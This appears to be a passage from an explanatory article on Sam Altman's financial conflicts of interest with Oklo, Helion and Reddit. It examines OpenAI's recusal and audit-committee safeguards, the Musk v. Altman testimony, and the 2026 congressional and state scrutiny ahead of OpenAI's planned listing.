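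Altman's departure removed a modest procedural obstacle to a contract with OpenAI. Oklo's policy on related-party transactions covers its directors, shareholders with more than 5%, and firms that employ any of them. While Altman was a director, an OpenAI contract worth more than $120,000 would generally have needed approval from Oklo's audit committee. After he left, it no longer did, provided that he owned no more than 5%. In June 2025 the committee approved an advisory contract with the firm of Klein, who is still a director, for a retainer of $250,000 a quarter. It could also have approved an OpenAI contract while Altman was chairman, but both companies would have faced harder questions about it.

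OpenAI's competitors had a different reason to want Altman, its chief executive, to step down as Oklo's chairman. A data centre operator that buys power years ahead has to tell the supplier where it plans to build and how fast it expects to grow. Few competitors would want to share those plans with Oklo while Altman chaired it.

Oklo's shares fell 12% in after-hours trading on the news of Altman's exit. Investors seem to have valued his presence, or read his departure as a loss of confidence, and to have given less weight to the contracts that his exit might allow. After-hours trading is thin, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of his value to the company. The shares still ended 2025 at more than three times their price a year earlier.

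Altman also left Helion's board in March 2026 while keeping his shares. OpenAI had already signed one agreement with Helion by then, whereas he left Oklo's board before any known deal with OpenAI.

### Oklo's customers

As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Oklo have announced no contract, more than 19 months after Altman's exit as chairman cleared the way for one. They could have a private understanding, but Oklo publicises even non-binding agreements and would have strong reason to advertise a customer as famous as OpenAI.

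Oklo has announced agreements with several other data centre companies. The table shows how many 75-megawatt Auroras each would require.

| Customer | Power | Auroras needed | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | 500 MW | 7 | Agreement signed in April 2024 |
| Prometheus Hyperscale | 100 MW | 2 | Non-binding letter of intent, May 2024 |
| Two unnamed data centre companies | Up to 750 MW | 10 | Partnerships announced in November 2024 |
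| Switch | Up to 12 GW | 160 | Non-binding master agreement to 2044, December 2024 |
| Meta | 1.2 GW | 16 | Agreement with advance payment for power |

Switch accounts for more than 80% of this power, but its agreement doesn't oblige it to buy any. The short seller Kerrisdale Capital, which profits if Oklo's shares fall, has argued that Oklo's schedule is too optimistic and that the company lacks a long-term supply of enriched uranium, Data Center Dynamics reported. The concern about fuel is reasonable, because Aurora runs on uranium enriched well beyond the level ordinary reactors use, and American companies so far produce very little of it.

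Meta's agreement is more substantial because Meta is paying in advance. Oklo is using the money to help buy fuel from the enrichment company Centrus, under contracts the two companies signed in November 2026. The contracts cover fuel for up to five Auroras for several years, with deliveries starting in 2029. Five Auroras would produce 375 megawatts, a little under a third of what Oklo plans for Meta's campus, and Oklo may use some of the fuel elsewhere. Altman's exit may have made it easier for Meta, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to sign.

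Oklo announced the fuel contracts from Pike County, Ohio, where Centrus has its enrichment plant and OpenAI has leased its campus of about 8 gigawatts. OpenAI will need new power plants there, so Oklo could become a convenient supplier, though it would be a small one for years. The five Auroras that Centrus has agreed to fuel would together meet less than 5% of the campus's demand, and Meta has already paid towards the first of them.

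## The dispute over whether disclosure and recusal were enough

### What the 2023 board knew

Altman's outside investments contributed to his brief removal from OpenAI well before he left either energy company's board. OpenAI's directors fired him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Business Today, some who voted to remove him felt that he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Quartz reported that Helen Toner, one of those directors, later complained on a podcast that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

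This complaint applies less well to Helion. Altman's chairmanships of Helion and Oklo had been public since at least 2021, and Zilis testified that the board knew of his interest in Helion. But the directors seem to have lacked a full list of his holdings, which included hundreds of startups, so they couldn't ask about stakes they didn't know he had.

The dispute was also about more than the investments. In November 2023, Latitude Media wrote that they were an unlikely cause of Altman's firing. Toner told the court in 2026 that the grounds included a lack of "honesty and candor" and resistance to the board's oversight. Another former director, McCauley, said that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to Piedmont Exedra. Such doubts weaken disclosure as a remedy, because directors who distrust a chief executive can't rely on what he tells them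 about his holdings.

Altman was back within days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and concluded that the board had "broad discretion" to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", Gerut (2024) reported. That finding does not rule out poor disclosure. Altman said in court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

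### The audit committee and its unpublished policy

After Altman's return, a new board created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict of interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

In 2024, the Wall Street Journal valued Altman's holdings at at least $2.8 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the newspaper that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments" and that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed all potential conflicts.

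Outsiders can't check the first claim, because OpenAI had still not published the policy's details when the Journal wrote about it again in April 2026. The policy might require Altman to hand a whole negotiation to someone who doesn't report to him, or it might only forbid him to vote, and he could have complied fully in either case. It is also unclear whether the committee reviewed the 2024 Helion agreement before OpenAI signed it, and whether anyone compared Helion with other suppliers.

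Private companies often don't publish such policies, so the secrecy isn't evidence that this one is weak. But it leaves the public relying on the word of Taylor, who chairs the board whose supervision is in question.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. Wieder reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that the complaint also alleged self-dealing through companies in which Altman had stakes, including Helion. Musk had his own reasons to attack Altman. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and later folded it into SpaceX, and he was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI.

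Zilis, the former director who testified about the early Helion proposal, is close to Musk. She worked for him at SpaceX, Neuralink and Tesla, has four children with him, and passed him information about OpenAI after he left its board in 2018. Her testimony that Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests and did not vote helped the defence, so her ties to Musk make it more believable. Her criticism of the deal helped Musk, so it deserves more caution. She called it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", Local News Matters reported. That description was still fair, because the deal was to buy fusion power from a company that had never sold any.

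(Zilis had a conflict of her own. She told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board let her stay.)

Altman's testimony suggests that his recusal was narrow. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him what it had covered in his dealings with Helion, and he answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. He also acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing, and that he had been doing this work while he chaired Helion.

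OpenAI's deal with Reddit in May 2024 shows how loosely the word "recusal" can be used. Altman helped negotiate the $200 million agreement while he held a large stake in Reddit. He testified that it arose from mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. Reuters reported that he called this a "standard corporate recusal". But a board that sees only the final terms can't easily tell what a disinterested negotiator would have obtained.

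Altman's testimony suggests that he may have kept a greater distance from the two Helion agreements. *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026) reports that Taylor supported him in court, calling him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside companies. Altman said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. His lawyers later dismissed Molo's cross-examination as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

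Two law professors also testified about OpenAI's governance, though neither appears to have discussed Helion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said it was unacceptable for a chief executive to withhold complete and reliable information from a nonprofit's board. He relied on facts that Molo asked him to assume. John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong, but they mainly disagreed over whether the nonprofit had received fair value in its deals with Microsoft.

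On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed Musk's claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Because the verdict rested on timing, it settled nothing about Altman's conflicts of interest, including whether his recusals were adequate.

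### The House letter and the attorneys general

On 8 May, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether insiders use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they own (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The letter cited the proposed $500 million investment in Helion, which would have fitted that theory well, but OpenAI had refused to make the investment.

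In his letter, Comer asked for a briefing from an OpenAI officer who oversees the audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about the committee and OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies. He set a deadline of 22 May. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony, but the letter contains no such demand and isn't a subpoena. Comer had supported Musk's government cost-cutting work in 2025, which gives OpenAI's allies some reason to suspect his motives. He still asked for the right documents, since they would show what Altman's recusal was supposed to cover.

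On 12 May ten Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely. (Wegmann and colleagues had seen a copy with six states, a number some later coverage repeated.) They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the company joined the indexes the funds track, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", in wording published by the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. No court or regulator has made such a finding.

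Their requests were more useful than the accusation. Columbia Gorge News reported that they wanted OpenAI to disclose Altman's direct and indirect investments in every company that does or may do business with OpenAI. They also asked it to list each deal he had sought for a company in which he had a stake, and to explain how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it. The remaining requests concerned the 2023 board's findings about his candour and the safeguards that would apply after the listing.

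OpenAI's critics extend beyond Republicans and allies of Musk. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, has also written to the SEC. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two coalition members, urged the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. It also said that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but gave no indication that the investigation covered Altman's investments.

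### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI did not immediately comment on either official letter, and the SEC declined to comment on the states' request. As of early December 2026, Comer's committee doesn't appear to have announced a next step. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to him by then either, though it may have briefed the committee in private.

OpenAI's listing documents should eventually reveal more. When the company announced its confidential filing on 8 June, it said "we expect it to leak", according to Fortune (2026), and part of the filing has since leaked. OpenAI paid 45% of its first-quarter spending to related parties, according to 新智元, relaying a report by The Information.

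Much of that related-party spending went to investors such as Microsoft that also supply OpenAI with computing, rather than to Altman's companies. Helion probably received little or none of it, because OpenAI has never bought any of its power. Related-party spending is a poor measure of this conflict of interest because an agreement can cost OpenAI nothing for years and still make Altman's shares more valuable.

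The public version of the filing will probably have to describe the Helion agreements, given the size of Altman's stake. SEC rules don't generally require a company to list deals it turned down, so the $500 million proposal could go unmentioned unless OpenAI volunteers it or the SEC's staff ask for it. The attorneys general's request for rejected deals would cover it. Altman has put off the listing because of public alarm over AI safety, according to Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

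### Influence before the vote

Altman's critics object that a chief executive can steer a deal without voting on it. The late 2022 proposal supports this objection, because Altman had vouched for Helion before the directors had anything to approve. He also leads the planning that determines how much electricity OpenAI wants, and betting on an unproven supplier looks more sensible when a company expects to need 30 gigawatts rather than three.

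Altman's defenders can answer that the directors knew about his stake and could discount his advice. Somebody has to bring ideas to a board, and Altman knew more about new energy companies than most people in AI. He also recognized early that OpenAI would need a great deal of power.

OpenAI's need for power is a reason to look for suppliers, but not a reason to choose Helion in particular. Directors who know that advice is biased still need another source, preferably someone who can compare Helion with its rivals and with ordinary power plants. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's directors had one in 2022 or 2024. Without one, they could guess that Altman was too enthusiastic, but not by how much. The critics have the stronger argument about the 2022 proposal. The March 2026 agreement is harder to judge, because Altman may really have stayed out of it.

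### Staff who answer to the shareholder

When Altman recuses himself, people who work for him take over. Suppose OpenAI eventually buys 5 gigawatts from Helion, the amount the companies discussed for 2030, and the plants run all year. One extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost OpenAI about $438 million a year. If Altman still owned 29.5% of Helion, his share would be about $130 million a year before tax. An OpenAI negotiator who got Helion to lower its price by a cent would cost Altman that amount, and he has power over her career.

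Brockman also backs Helion, so he can't easily step in for Altman. According to the House letter, Brockman holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. With both men out of the decision, their subordinates must judge a deal that OpenAI's two most prominent executives have a financial reason to welcome.

OpenAI refused to put $500 million into Helion even though Altman wanted the investment, which is the best evidence that the safeguards can work. If the audit committee is as independent as Taylor says, it doesn't depend on Altman's goodwill.

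The refusal doesn't show how well the process worked. OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time and might have refused any fusion company. Even an independent committee depends on staff for technical and commercial analysis, which will be worse if they are afraid to write down their doubts, as some were here. It is also much easier to question a large payment to a struggling company than to spot a slightly generous price in a long power contract, and employees may be less willing to fight over the price.

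### A contract's value before any power flows

A contract with OpenAI can raise a supplier's value as soon as investors hear of it. The effect is easier to see at a listed company like Reddit than at Helion. Reddit's shares rose 13% on news of its OpenAI deal. Altman's Reddit stake was worth more than $600 million when the company went public earlier that year. If he still held all of it at around that value, he gained roughly $80 million on paper.

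The size of a company's contract with OpenAI is a poor guide to how much Altman gains. OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker Cerebras is worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake there was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025. Even if it has since grown sixfold, as 新智元 reports, his gain is about $16 million. Helion has delivered nothing to OpenAI, yet a 10% rise in its June valuation would be worth about $460 million to him.

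One reply is that Altman invested long before these deals. He made his biggest known investment in Helion before ChatGPT existed, which is good evidence that he didn't originally buy the shares to profit from OpenAI's contracts. But he also joined Helion's January 2025 funding round, after OpenAI had signed its first agreement with the company. His older shares also give him the same reason to favour Helion as newer ones would.

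Recusal can't remove this gain, because Altman's shares would rise in value when OpenAI signed even if he had never mentioned Helion to anyone there. OpenAI could have claimed part of the increase by asking for Helion shares, or the right to buy some cheaply, in return for the use of its name. The reported terms of the agreements include neither. A right to buy electricity may still be a good deal for OpenAI if it costs little, and a deal can benefit both OpenAI and Altman. The board must make sure that OpenAI isn't giving up something valuable for too little because its chief executive benefits.

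### Shares after the resignation

Helion responded to the courtroom criticism by saying that Altman had recused himself and left its board. Leaving ended his duty to act in Helion's interest, but unlike his exit from Oklo, it came late, more than three years after he first took the idea of a deal to OpenAI's board.

In 2023, Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer in the Bay Area, told Latitude Media that when someone has interests in companies that do business with each other, it is "very hard to avoid self dealing transactions", and that this was a widespread problem in Silicon Valley. Investors there routinely back companies that buy from one another, but few of them run a customer as large as OpenAI while owning about a third of a possible supplier.

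Altman could remove the conflict by selling his Helion shares gradually, or reduce it by promising to give away any further gains, but nothing public suggests he has done either. By promising to stay recused after he left Helion's board, he accepted his critics' point that resigning did not end the conflict.
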